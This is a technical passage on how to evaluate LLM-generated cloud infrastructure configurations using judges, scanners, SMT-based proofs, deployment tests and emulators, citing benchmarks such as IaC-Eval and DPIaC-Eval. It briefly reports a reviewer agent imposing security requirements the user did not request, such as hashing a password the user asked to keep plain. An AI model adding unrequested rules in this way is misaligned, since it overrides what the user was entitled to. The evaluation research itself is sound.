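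Judges can also reject a correct configuration because it lacks something the user didn't ask for. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* cites earlier work in which a judge was too strict, demanding unnecessary error handling. In ReGeNet, one agent makes the change and a second agent, running on the same model, reviews it before the final scoring. Zilberman and colleagues examined 32 cases in which this review lowered the score, and in six of them the reviewer pushed for stronger security than the task specified. One change replaced a plain-text password that the user had explicitly requested with a hashed one. For the example database, a judge might similarly insist on a customer-managed encryption key.

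Finally, the same judge can give different verdicts on the same file. In eight of those 32 cases, the apparent decline came from GPT-4o interpreting the scoring key differently on two occasions, even though its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was 0. This noise matters because the average benefit that Zilberman and colleagues report for the review step is only 0.99 points out of 100. Verdicts also shift with the choice of model, the task format and the wording of the prompt, according to the literature reviewed in *Bias in the Loop* (2026).

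Repeating the judgement reduces random variation. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three verdicts is right 89.6% of the time. Repetition does not correct a misconception, because the judge will make the same mistake each time.

Testing a judge before relying on it takes little effort. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) presents an open-source library that generates such tests. It changes answers so that the correct verdict flips, alters the formatting, paraphrases or lengthens the text, and repeats identical questions. For the database, a tester could give the judge the correct file, the same file with its lines reordered, and a version with one day of backups. The judge should accept the first two every time and always reject the third.

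### Requirements that nobody turned into a rule

Despite these weaknesses, a judge can consider requirements that nobody wrote down in advance, which a fixed rule can't. For example, it can object to an access policy that permits everything, which IaC-Eval's rules would accept. It can also accept an Aurora cluster or an unexpected resource name that a rule would reject. When a judge and the rules disagree, the rules may be wrong.

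This advantage applies most to open-ended questions, such as whether a design suits its purpose, but Shaw's judge did worst and the experts agreed least on those questions. Treating the judge's objections as leads is safer than treating its approval as proof. A person or a program can check an objection such as "no rule lets the web servers reach port 5432" against the plan, whereas a bare "pass" doesn't identify anything to check or show whether the judge considered the port at all.

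## Security scanners and proofs of what can never happen

Failed logins can't prove that "only our web servers can reach" the database, since IPv4, the older internet protocol, alone has about 4.3 billion addresses to try. AWS makes the same point about Cedar, its language for application permissions, saying that most teams test sample questions, such as whether Alice can view a certain document, and that this catches only the obvious problems.

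Security scanners check prohibitions by looking for settings that often lead to breaches. Formal analysis tools translate the configuration into logic and search for any access the user has ruled out.

### Fixed rules

Checkov and Trivy are scanners with built-in rules, each describing a setting that the rule's author considers unsafe. Checkov parses the configuration, finds the resources that a rule covers, and tests their attributes. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) gives the example of a rule that fails a launch configuration (a template for starting servers) unless it encrypts the servers' disks. Other rules follow references from one resource to another.

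The scanner applies the same standard catalogue to everyone and doesn't take the request as input, so a clean scan of the database file doesn't show that only the web servers can connect. Suppose a rule fails any security group that opens a port to the whole internet. An agent could open port 5432 to 10.0.0.0/8, a block of private addresses that many companies use for their entire internal network, and the file would pass. It would also pass if the agent left out the database, because the scanner would have nothing to flag.

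Scanners can also reject what the user wanted. Someone who asks for a public website served from a bucket in S3, AWS's file storage service, wants anyone to be able to read the files. A rule against public buckets flags the setting that allows this, and an agent that changes the setting to satisfy the rule takes the site offline.

### What scans of generated files find

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* ran both scanners on files from seven models that had passed `terraform validate`. A file passed Checkov only if it broke no rule at all, and passed Trivy if it had no finding of medium severity or higher. These are the results for the three commercial models when the prompt named individual scanner rules and the attributes they require:

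| Model | Files scanned | Passed both | Passed only Trivy | Passed only Checkov | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 134 | 31 | 93 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 106 | 2 | 82 | 0 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 146 | 2 | 22 | 0 | 122 |

Of the same Claude files, 23.1% passed Checkov and 92.5% passed Trivy. In this sample, Trivy rejected no file that Checkov had passed, although the paper concludes that the two scanners complement each other. Part of the gap in pass rates arises because a trivial finding was enough to fail a file in Checkov but not in Trivy.

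When the prompt did not mention security, none of the three models produced a file that passed Checkov, and only 11 of their files passed Trivy. An earlier benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, found a similarly low pass rate of 8.4% for CloudFormation templates, even after several rounds of feedback.

These rates make the files look more dangerous than they probably are. With the most detailed prompts, the most common findings across all seven models were buckets without event notifications (583) and buckets without a copy in another region (534). Most people who ask for a bucket don't want notifications or a second copy. A second copy costs more and could break a requirement to keep data in one country.

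Some findings may also come from the scanner's limits. GPT-5.4 produced 51 files that passed Trivy with general security guidance, but only 24 with the detailed prompts. The paper attributes the drop to more elaborate designs, with references between resources that Trivy could not resolve. If so, some of the files that failed may have been secure.

Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, ran Checkov on eleven models' answers to all 458 IaC-Eval requests. The models had up to five attempts to produce a valid file. The files typically broke between five and fifteen rules each. None of the violations was critical, and 72% to 77% of each model's violations were at the two lowest severity levels.

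Hase and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 score how well each file met its request. Most files from the newer OpenAI models received the top score, so a file can apparently do what the user asked and still break ten scanner rules. Raw violation counts are a poor way to compare models, because they grew with the number of resources in a file and leave out files that Checkov could not parse. GPT-5 mini had 3,925 violations, while CodeLlama 7B, a much weaker model that wrote fewer resources, had 2,227.

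### Repairs that satisfy the scanner

An agent can respond to a finding by changing the file until the finding disappears, which doesn't always make the file better. Chauhan's framework, IaC-Guard-V, puts each repair through three gates:

1. Checkov can parse the repaired file.
2. The rule that prompted the repair no longer fails.
3. No other rule fails that passed before the repair.

It also counts the changed lines but doesn't limit their number. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to repair the launch configuration whose disks were unencrypted. The model stopped the servers from getting public addresses, which looks like a security improvement, but left the disks unencrypted. The second gate caught this, and the model added the encryption after it received the scanner's output.

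Chauhan tested three ways of requesting a repair on 50 faulty Terraform files. These are the shares of repairs that passed all three gates:

| Model | General instruction | Rule and resource named | Feedback, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

Every repair passed the first gate, parsing, so that check can't distinguish successful repairs from failed ones here. The general instruction did not tell the model which problem to fix, so some failures in that column may be sensible repairs of a different problem.

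Surprisingly, naming the rule made the results worse. Chauhan suggests the models tended to repair the named resource but not others in the same file that broke the same rule. The files come from Checkov's test suite, which often includes several faulty resources in one file. The second gate tests the whole file, so it can reject a correct repair of the resource named in the prompt. Chauhan confirmed this problem in two files.

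The gates can also accept bad repairs. The third gate compares which rules fail, but not which resources fail them. If one security group already breaks a rule, a repair can make another group break the same rule and still pass the gate. A repair could even delete the faulty resource, such as an unencrypted database. This clears the finding about the database's encryption, and the repair passes as long as the rest of the file causes no new findings. Chauhan does not test whether repairs preserve the user's intent, leaving that for future work with human reviewers.

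*TerraProbe* (2026) adds more checks after the scanner. Of 96 repairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, 83.3% removed the finding they were meant to fix, but only 39.6% produced a plan, and 10.4% passed a scan with all of Checkov's rules. The last two figures may be somewhat low, because planning used made-up credentials and the full scan counts problems that may have been in the original file. Even so, counting removed findings greatly overstates how often the repaired file is ready to use.

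### Searching for one forbidden connection

A formal analysis starts from the user's prohibition and looks for a way to break it. For the database, let *R* be the set of sources that the configuration permits to connect on port 5432, and *W* the set of web servers. The requirement is that nothing remains when the web servers are taken out of the permitted sources:

*R* \ *W* = ∅

The tool describes each set by a condition on an unknown source *s*, then uses a solver to look for an *s* that is in *R* but not in *W*. The solver is usually an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that can prove or disprove formulas about such things as strings, dates and IP addresses, as All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019) explains. The solver either finds such a source, which is a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

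In the correct configuration, the group `db` admits the members of the web servers' group, here called `web`. The formula is:

```text
s is in web   AND   s is not in web
```

No source can satisfy both halves. The solver therefore proves the requirement for all sources without trying any of them individually.

Now suppose someone asks the agent to let a reporting tool read the database, and the agent adds a second security group with this rule:

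```hcl
resource "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule" "reporting" {
  security_group_id = aws_security_group.reporting.id
  ip_protocol       = "tcp"
  from_port         = 5432
  to_port           = 5432
  cidr_ipv4         = "10.0.0.0/16"
}
```

The agent attaches both groups to the database. AWS permits a connection if any attached group permits it, so the formula becomes:

```text
(s is in web   OR   address of s is in 10.0.0.0/16)
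AND   s is not in web
```

This time the solver finds a solution, which might be a machine at 10.0.7.20 that belongs only to the group `build`. A check that reads only the group `db` would still pass, because that group hasn't changed. A scanner rule against opening ports to the whole internet would also pass, because the new range is private. The user can judge this counterexample without knowing Terraform, because they only have to say whether a build server should be able to connect to the customer database.

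The solver doesn't go through the range address by address. An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, and every address in 10.0.0.0/16 starts with the same 16 bits. The condition on the address is therefore a single comparison, which ignores the last 16 bits and covers 65,536 addresses:

```text
(address AND 0xFFFF0000) = 0x0A000000
```

An empty *R* would also satisfy the requirement, so the tool must also search for a web server that can't connect, which tests whether *W* \ *R* is empty. If both searches find nothing, the permitted sources are exactly the web servers.

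### AWS's analysis of access policies

AWS uses this method on access policies, which determine who may do what with a resource such as a bucket. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano et al., 2018) describes the tool, Zelkova. A policy consists of statements that allow or deny requests, and a request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. Zelkova turns the policy into a formula whose variables are the person or program making the request, the action and the resource. The user writes the property to check as a second policy that allows the most access the real one should give, and Zelkova checks whether the real policy allows any request that the second does not.

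One of their examples shows why matching patterns in the text is not enough. Two policies for a message queue let anyone send a message if it comes from a particular source. The first uses an ordinary comparison. The second adds the prefix `ForAllValues`, which makes the condition true when a request includes no source, so anyone can send messages by leaving the source out. A check that only looked for a condition on the source would accept both policies, but Zelkova identifies the second as allowing public access. The missing retention value caused a similar false accept in the Rego rule for backups.

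Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen queries within 160 milliseconds. If it can't handle part of a policy or times out, it returns "unknown", which an automated pipeline should not count as a pass.

A request often depends on several policies, and analysing them separately can give the wrong answer. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace that tries to read a bucket in a different AWS account. The bucket's policy allows Ace's account but doesn't mention Ace, and a policy in Ace's account lets Ace read the bucket. AWS allows the request because the account can pass its permission on to Ace. A tool that required each policy to allow Ace directly would wrongly conclude that Ace has no access, which would be a false accept if the user wanted to keep Ace out.

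Their newer tool models how permissions pass from accounts to roles and users. They tested it on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and its results matched those of AWS's authorization engine every time. The tests varied how policies combine and relied on Zelkova for the meaning of each policy. Barnett and colleagues also wrote a program that followed AWS's public documentation. It missed two unusual cases, which led AWS to revise the documentation. Anyone outside AWS who built a model from the earlier documentation could have made the same mistakes.

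Many users never write their own property and rely on a ready-made one, such as "this bucket is not public". In *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*, D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain that Zelkova's definition of "public" depends partly on whether a policy admits more than a certain number of IP addresses. They add that AWS wanted a definition that needs no information from the customer, so that blocking public access takes one click. Such a definition can't take into account which servers the customer had in mind, so a resource may be "not public" and still open to hundreds of machines that the customer meant to exclude.

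Another option is to list who has access and have the user check the list. *Stratified abstraction of access control policies* describes the method behind AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, which condenses a complex policy into a short set of statements about who can reach a resource. The user doesn't need to think of the right property in advance, but must still notice any entry that shouldn't be there.

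### Routes through a network

A security group can permit a connection even when no route exists to carry the traffic, so a complete analysis has to include routing. In the worked example, if no route leads from 10.0.7.20 to the database, the counterexample can't happen, and an analysis of security groups alone would reject a safe configuration.

Batfish, which Clarify uses to test router rules, can simulate how a network's routers would forward traffic, using only their configuration files. A program can then check properties such as reachability (traffic from this router can get to that address range) and isolation (traffic from this router can't get there). *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) uses these checks to grade models' repairs in a benchmark called Cornetto.

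Cornetto contains 231 faulty networks with 20 to 754 devices. For each one, the researchers generate a working configuration, use Batfish to derive the properties it satisfies (12,700 on average), and insert one to eight faults. The model receives the faulty files, a map of the network and the violated properties, and returns a patch. Batfish then simulates the patched network to check which properties hold. On average, the faults changed 0.44% of the configuration lines but 6.8% of the properties, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect.

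The benchmark scores repairs and new damage together:

fix score = restored properties / (originally violated + newly violated properties)

Suppose a network violates 100 properties, and a patch restores 90 of them but breaks 20 others. The fix score is 90/120, or 75%. A check limited to the original 100 violations would report 90% and miss the 20 new ones.

GPT-5.2 had the highest average fix score, 57.8%, but it completely repaired only 25.5% of the networks without breaking anything. Claude 4.5 Opus repaired almost as many, 24.3%, and caused less than half as much new damage by the benchmark's measure. Newer models have replaced both, and neither could use Batfish's results to revise its repairs, so a current agent with that feedback could probably score higher.

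Cornetto's specification contains everything the working network did, including behaviour its operator may not have cared about. For example, it records how many paths share the traffic to a destination, so a repair that delivers all the traffic over a different number of paths would count as damaging, which may be a false reject.

The benchmark also tests each network only with all its links working. When a link fails, traffic takes another route, which might bypass a firewall. Testing every combination of failures quickly becomes impractical, since a network with 100 links has 4,950 ways to lose two of them. Some verifiers instead treat the state of each link as another unknown in the formula, so that one search covers every combination.

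### Where a proof can mislead

A proof covers only the property in the formula. In the database example, if an agent puts a build server in the group `web`, the server enters both *R* and *W*, so *R* \ *W* stays empty. Defining *W* as the specific servers that run the website would catch this. The property also covers only connections to port 5432. Someone with permission to restore a backup could copy the data into a new database and read it there, which the user would probably consider a breach of "only our web servers".

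The model of the system can also be wrong. Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026), in *Self-evolving network verifiers*, point out that experts write network models by hand, while real routers depart from the published standards and change between software releases. They propose that a coding agent maintain the model. For a given network and set of working links, a reference system computes the actual routes, and two searches compare them with the model:

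- Can the model produce exactly these routes? It should be able to.
- Can the model produce any different routes? It should not.

Each disagreement goes back to the agent, which edits the model until all the tests pass. A second agent reads the new code and writes harder tests. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 to add three routing features to an existing verifier, for about $19 to $42 per run.

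One of these features involved the series of tie-breakers that routers use to choose between otherwise equal routes. The agents first put two of the tie-breakers in the order given by the published standard, but the reference system used the opposite order, following the router software FRRouting. A verifier that followed the standard could have proved a property that fails on routers running FRRouting.

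The method reduces the risk of such errors but doesn't remove it. For two of the three features, including this one, the reference system was Batfish, which is itself a model. The generated model passed all the final tests, but in most runs it had also passed an earlier set before the second agent found new cases that it failed. There is no guarantee that the agent found every such case. The researchers note that hand-written models have the same weakness, because their developers also rely on a finite number of tests.

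A small modelling error is enough to turn a proof into a false accept. Suppose the author of a model for AWS believed that every attached security group must permit a connection, when in fact one is enough. For the database with the reporting group, the formula would be:

```text
s is in web   AND   address of s is in 10.0.0.0/16
AND   s is not in web
```

No source satisfies this, so the tool would report a proof that only the web servers can connect. A single login attempt from the build server at 10.0.7.20 would show that the proof was wrong.

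## Deploying the configuration in a cloud account or an emulator

Deploying a configuration tests it against AWS itself, whereas a proof relies on somebody's model of how AWS behaves. Because AWS accepts or rejects each resource, deployment catches errors that `terraform plan` misses, such as the made-up machine size or the pair of subnets in one availability zone. However, the tester must pay for real resources and wait for them to start, and the result shows only what happened in one account on one day.

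### The steps of a deployment test

A test of the example configuration could go as follows:

1. The tester sets up an AWS account with nothing in it and uses credentials that work only there.
2. Terraform applies the configuration. It creates the networks and security groups, then the database, and reports an error if AWS refuses any of them.
3. A script asks AWS for each resource and compares its settings with the expected ones.
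4. Terraform computes a second plan, which should contain no changes.
5. Terraform destroys everything it created, and the script confirms that the account is empty.

Reading the settings back can reveal values that were missing from the plan. If the agent omitted the backup line, the plan contained no retention period, but the running database has one. In HashiCorp's tutorial, AWS put off a storage change until the next maintenance window, which the second plan would catch. However, an empty second plan shows only that the resources match the configuration, even if the configuration is wrong.

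In this example, deletion leaves the final snapshot, `site-db-final`, in the account, where it adds to the bill. If the tester forgets to remove the snapshot, the next run of the same test fails during deletion because the name is already in use.

If every step succeeds, the tester knows that AWS accepted each setting and combination of settings, that the names were free, and that the account's quotas were large enough. Checking whether the site works requires tests of the running system, because AWS reports a web server as running once the machine has started, even if the script that should have installed the web software failed.

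### DPIaC-Eval and IaCGen

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, built DPIaC-Eval, a benchmark of 153 CloudFormation tasks covering 58 AWS services. They chose CloudFormation because it groups a template's resources into a "stack", and deleting the stack removes them all.

The dataset started with about 900 templates from AWS's samples and from GitHub. Removing the longest left 850, of which 465 passed cfn-lint. Deployment testing cut the set to 200. After common problems such as missing parameter values and outdated references were repaired, 153 templates were kept. These were published templates, so failed deployments are not unique to language models.

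An engineer with three years of AWS experience wrote a request for each template, and two others reviewed the requests. The templates average 155 lines and seven resources, compared with 42 lines and four resources in IaC-Eval.

Zhang and colleagues also built IaCGen, which tests a model's answer in three stages and reports any failures to the model. The first stage runs yamllint, which checks YAML formatting, and the second runs cfn-lint. The third deploys the template in an AWS account with default quotas and no existing resources, then removes everything. The model gets up to six rounds of feedback at each stage. The first two rounds identify only the stage that failed, and the other four include the full error message.

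The table gives the share of tasks for which each model had produced a deployable template by a given attempt:

| Model | First attempt | Within 5 | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 30.2% | 64.9% | 91.6% | 95.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 26.8% | 66.7% | 86.9% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 42.5% | 56.9% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9% | 53.6% | 68.0% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
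| o3-mini | 20.8% | 39.0% | 66.2% | 72.1% |

Deployment failed for 42.7% of the syntactically correct templates. Within five attempts, Claude 3.5 produced a syntactically valid template for every task, but a deployable one for only 64.9% of tasks.

Some of the early failures were only matters of style. Two of the five most common errors were a substitution function with nothing to substitute (3.09% of all errors) and too many spaces inside brackets (2.92%). CloudFormation accepts the function and YAML allows the spaces, so AWS would probably have deployed some of these templates if IaCGen had submitted them. These errors probably lowered o3-mini's scores the most, because it made three quarters of the bracket errors.

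Zhang and colleagues then added up to four rounds of advice from a cloud engineer at each stage. All six models passed 90% within 25 attempts, and both Claude models reached 98%. But the engineer could consult the reference template, and some of the advice was as specific as telling the model to add the address range 10.0.0.0/16 to a network. A user without a reference template should expect lower rates. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, though, and newer ones would probably do better without help.

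### Intent and security in the same benchmark

To find out whether the templates matched the requests, Zhang and colleagues drew a random sample of 51 tasks. A cloud engineering expert listed the resources each task required and the attributes those resources needed, and wrote the attribute requirements as custom Checkov rules. Each model's last template for the task then had to satisfy the list:

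| Requirement met | Average over six models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All required resources | 58.8% | 51.0–64.7% |
| All required attributes | 40.5% | 35.3–47.1% |
| Both | 25.2% | 21.6–31.4% |

The score covers the last template a model generated, and Zhang and colleagues don't state that all of those templates had deployed. The sample may therefore mix templates that deployed but missed the intent with templates that never deployed, so the figures don't show that three quarters of deployable templates are wrong.

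The requirements may also be stricter than the requests. The engineers who wrote the requests deliberately avoided prescribing implementation details, while the expert's rules require specific attributes and values. A template with a different but acceptable implementation would fail. IaC-Eval's rules produced false rejects in the same way. Nekrasov and Jouini reviewed those rules, but nobody has done a similar review of the expert's rules.

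The two requirements also overlap less than expected. The percentages correspond to 124 of 306 templates that had every required attribute, and only 77 of those also had every required resource. The other 47 lacked a required resource but passed all the attribute rules. Either the missing resources needed no particular attributes, or some rules passed because there was nothing to test.

The security results show that second problem more clearly. The generated templates passed 75.3% of Checkov's individual checks, and 20.2% of the templates broke no rule. That share fell to 8.4% when Zhang and colleagues left out the templates to which no Checkov rule applied, which implies that about 13% of all the templates had a clean scan only because Checkov had nothing to check. Buckets, Lambda functions and security groups accounted for 55.1% of the failures. As with other Checkov results, the 8.4%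 is weak evidence of how many templates were dangerous.

### Failures that come from the account or the request

A correct configuration can fail to deploy because of the account or region it runs in. By default, AWS allows five virtual networks per region, so a tester who runs several copies of the example test in parallel will soon hit the limit, and a copy will fail even though it is identical to the ones that succeeded. AWS also doesn't offer every service or machine size in every region.

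A deployment can fail because a name is already taken. If another test in the same account has already created a database called `site-db`, the example fails even though it would work in the user's account, so the rejection is false. But the test is right to reject a file that creates an S3 bucket called `backups`, which will fail almost anywhere because bucket names are normally unique across all AWS customers.

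Valid operations can also fail because of their timing. In *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent six operations to Azure from three separate sessions. Two of the operations tried to add different subnets to the same network at the same time. Azure accepted one and rejected the other because it allows only one such change to a network at a time. All six operations succeeded when run one after another.

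The most common error in DPIaC-Eval was a parameter without a value, which accounted for 14.69% of all errors. The missing value was often an existing network, a subnet, or the key pair for logging in to a server. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models assumed these already existed and left blanks for the user to fill in. That is reasonable if the user does have a network, and the error then reflects a gap in the request. In an automated test with an empty account, nobody can fill in the blank, so the template fails.

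The usual remedy in the study was to tell the model to create the missing item as a new resource. The template then deploys, but if the user's web servers run in an existing network, a new network for the database would have no connection to them, and the site couldn't reach its data. The deployment test would then have falsely rejected the original template and falsely accepted the repaired one.

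Inventing a value has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues illustrate parameters with a template that sends notifications to an email address, which defaults to `test@example.com`. The template deploys without any input, but the user will never receive a notification unless someone changes the default.

### Wrong configurations that deploy

Suppose the agent answers the example request with the correct configuration except for one line:

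```hcl
multi_az = false
```

AWS creates the database in a single availability zone. The web servers can connect, the backups run, a second plan shows no changes, and deletion works. The subnet group also looks right because RDS requires it to span two zones even without a standby. The user would notice the missing standby only if the database's zone failed. A single-zone database starts sooner and costs about half as much, so it would score better on a test that rewarded speed or low cost.

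The script that reads settings back from AWS would catch the missing standby if someone had written it to check for one. But a rule could have checked the same line in the plan before anyone paid for a database. Deployment is most useful for finding what the plan doesn't show, such as values that AWS chooses and combinations of settings that it rejects.

These variants of the example show how a test in an empty account can be right or wrong:

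| Configuration | Result of the test | Compared with the request |
|---|---|---|
| No standby | Passes | False accept |
| No inbound rule in the group `db` | Passes | False accept, because the web servers can't connect |
| Both subnets in one zone | Fails on apply | Right |
| Database placed in the user's existing network | Fails on apply, because the test account has no such network | False reject |
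| Deletion protection turned on | Applies, but Terraform can't delete the database | False reject if the test counts failed deletions |

Deletion protection is a sensible setting for a production database, and Vanta's checklist requires it, but it blocks the clean-up after a test deployment. A tester can turn it off beforehand, or record whether deletion succeeds separately from the test result.

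### What an emulator imitates

An emulator is software that imitates a cloud provider's interface on a local machine. LocalStack, which imitates AWS, lets a tester run `terraform apply` without paying for AWS or risking real systems. Nekrasov and colleagues moved the IaC-Eval benchmark to LocalStack partly because AWS's network delays and request limits had slowed the original version.

According to *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), when a program requests a virtual machine from such an emulator, the emulator records a name, a state and a location and returns them when asked, but doesn't start a machine that could do real work. If it handles the example database the same way, it will store `multi_az = true` and return that value without keeping a standby. Reading the setting from the emulator would then give no more evidence than reading it in the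 plan.

Emulators cover only part of AWS. Bhatnagar and colleagues count 95 services in LocalStack, out of more than 240 that AWS offers. They also counted the API operations in Moto, the open-source program that LocalStack uses as its backend:

| AWS service | Operations | In Moto |
|---|---|---|
| EC2 (servers and networks) | 571 | 177 (31%) |
| DynamoDB (database) | 57 | 39 (68%) |
| EKS (Kubernetes) | 58 | 15 (26%) |
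| Network Firewall | 45 | 5 (11%) |

For Network Firewall, the emulator can create a firewall but not delete one, so a correct configuration would fail during clean-up.

Even the operations that an emulator supports don't always behave as they do in the real cloud. In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, Mazhar, Alam and colleagues (2025) sent identical calls to emulators and to the real clouds and compared the responses and the stored data. They tested LocalStack on S3 and DynamoDB, and Azurite, Microsoft's own emulator, on three Azure storage services. Of 255 operations, 94 (37%) behaved differently in at least one test. The share was 34% for S3 and 51% for DynamoDB. Of the 60 LocalStack operations that differed from AWS, 22 had passed all five kinds of test that LocalStack's developers use.

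Some differences between the emulator and the cloud cause false rejects. When Mazhar and colleagues asked for a backup of a DynamoDB table, AWS created it, but LocalStack returned an error because it had no such operation. An agent that received this error might remove backups that the user had requested.

Other differences cause false accepts. Bhatnagar and colleagues describe LocalStack deleting a virtual network that still had an internet gateway, which AWS refuses to do. Mazhar and colleagues found that emulators often skip authorization and accept requests on private resources that the cloud would deny. A configuration that gives a web server too few permissions could then pass every emulator test and fail in AWS. An emulator that ignores permissions also can't show that outsiders are denied access.

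Azure can restore a deleted storage container with its contents. For a restore request, Azurite returned the same response as Azure but created a new, empty container. A test of data recovery would therefore pass unless it checked the container's contents.

Mazhar and colleagues next ran the existing tests of ten software projects on both emulators and clouds. Results differed for 100 tests across five of the projects. Of these, 96 passed on the emulator and failed in the cloud, and 4 did the opposite. That ratio probably exaggerates how lenient emulators are, because nine of the ten projects already used emulators for routine testing, and their developers would have fixed or removed any test that failed there. In the comparison of individual LocalStack operations, false alarms outnumbered unsafe passes by 33 to 22.

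A single Azure project also accounts for 79 of the 100 tests. In ServiceStack, which uses S3 and DynamoDB, only 3 of 187 tests differed. Projects tend to use a small set of popular operations, and an ordinary configuration may do the same. The tests exercised application code rather than Terraform files, so the rates for infrastructure could be higher or lower.

### Emulators written by language models

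Developers write emulators by hand from the provider's documentation, which is slow work. LocalStack has had more than 800 contributors over ten years. Bhatnagar and colleagues propose that a language model read the documentation instead.

Their method restricts the model to describing each resource as a state machine, which consists of stored values and the operations that may change them. For a public internet address, the values might be its region and the network interface it belongs to. One operation attaches the address to an interface, but only if both are in the same region. Another deletes the address, but only if nothing uses it. A separate program, which people write once, runs these descriptions. Further tests compare the emulator with the real cloud, and the model corrects any differences.

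The prototype covered all 45 Network Firewall operations. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that its responses matched AWS's on 11 of 12 sequences of calls. When the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote ordinary emulator code without the state machines, only 3 matched. That code, for example, reported success when asked to start a server that was already running, whereas AWS returns an error.

Twelve sequences are too few to establish how reliable the method is. Documentation also has gaps, as Barnett and colleagues found with AWS's authorization rules. *MockMaster* (Asif, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach for application tests. It generates mock services from API specifications and can make them fail on purpose.

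### Terraform benchmarks that apply the result

Rootly AI Labs' *SRE-skills-bench*, a set of tests for models that do operations work, includes the *Terraform Generation Benchmark*, which applies each answer in LocalStack. The benchmark has 11 tasks, such as building a network with three subnets and three servers. It runs a formatting check, `init`, `validate`, `plan` and `apply` on each answer. It then confirms that the resources exist with the right settings, runs `plan` again, and destroys everything.

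Few answers reached deployment. Only four of the 16 models passed any task, and the best, DeepSeek Chat, passed three of the 11 (27%). Of all failures, 33% occurred at `init`, 21% were syntax errors and 13% occurred at `validate`. At least two thirds of the failures therefore happened before Terraform had made a plan, so we can learn little about deployment from these results.

They are also hard to reconcile with other studies. GPT-4o could plan 37% of IaC-Eval's tasks without help, yet most models passed nothing here. Rootly attributes many failures to incorrect provider configuration. A file has to direct Terraform to LocalStack to work in this test, so one written for AWS might fail for that reason alone. The suite's 2026 leaderboard has scores of up to 98.8%, but these average several kinds of task, including multiple-choice questions, and aren't deployment success rates.

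In MACOG, Khan and colleagues' system of cooperating agents, one agent applies the configuration in LocalStack for repeatable results and in short-lived cloud accounts for realistic ones. With GPT-5, the system scored 74.02 on IaC-Eval, compared with 56.93 without the deployment feedback. IaC-Eval never deploys anything, so the deployment errors apparently helped the model satisfy static rules as well. Part of the gain may come from `terraform plan`, which the same agent runs.

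### Cost, time and partial failure

A single deployment test is usually cheap, but the cost adds up over many runs. Mazhar and colleagues paid $74.50 to run one project's 189 cloud tests 500 times, which is about as many runs as they expect of a large project. Those tests used only storage. A configuration with databases and servers costs more to test, and the charges continue if the clean-up after a test fails.

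Time is often the tighter limit. IaCGen allows ten deployment attempts when an engineer helps. Creating the database from HashiCorp's tutorial ten times would take about 45 minutes, not counting deletion.

A deployment can also stop halfway. If AWS rejects the database's instance size after Terraform has created the network and security groups, Terraform leaves them in place. By default, CloudFormation deletes what it created if a new stack fails. With Terraform, the tester has to run `destroy`, which uses Terraform's state to identify the resources to delete. An agent that deletes its working folder after an error may delete the state too, and someone then has to find the leftover resources by hand.

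The error message may not show what went wrong. Li and colleagues point out that a rejection can come from outdated information, a hidden dependency, an exhausted quota or another operation in progress, and that the caller has to guess the cause. An agent that guesses wrong may rewrite a correct file when it only needed to wait and try again.

### Testing a change to a live system

An empty account is a poor test of a change to something that already exists. Suppose the example site has been running for a year, and a scanner reports that the database's storage is unencrypted. The agent adds one line:

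```hcl
storage_encrypted = true
```

In an empty account, Terraform creates an encrypted database and every step passes. In the live account, the same configuration leads Terraform to plan to destroy the existing database and create an empty one, because AWS can't encrypt the existing one in place. The plan would show the replacement, but an agent that has just seen a successful deployment might approve it anyway. The final snapshot would preserve the data, but the site would be without that data until someone restored the snapshot.

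Testing a change by applying it to the live system is worse, because other people and agents may be working there too. Li and colleagues describe two agents that share a virtual machine. One is asked to delete it, and the other is asked to delete and recreate it. If the first agent's request arrives after the second has deleted the machine, the request fails. The first agent then tries again and deletes the replacement. Each agent did what its user asked, but the result depended on timing.

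A safer test reproduces the starting state. The tester deploys the old configuration in a separate account, writes a few rows to the database, and then applies the new configuration on top. If the rows are gone afterwards, the change would also have deleted the customers' data.

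## Measuring what the deployed system does

A configuration can deploy with every setting in place and still produce a site that takes two seconds to respond. To check whether the example site meets its performance target, somebody has to send it requests and time the responses. A design that the tester never thought of can still pass, because the test works regardless of which resources or attributes the agent chose, although the result depends on how the tester measures.

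### Turning a requirement into a measurement

A behavioural test needs a quantity to measure, a load, a duration, a threshold and a rule for the verdict. The request supplies only some of these:

| Part of the test | One choice for the example site | What the request leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Time from sending a request to receiving the full answer | Which pages, from where, and whether an error page counts as an answer |
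| Load | 200 requests a second | Whether they arrive evenly or in bursts |
| Duration | Ten minutes | Everything, since the request mentions no period |
| Threshold | 300 ms for at least 95% of requests | Nothing |
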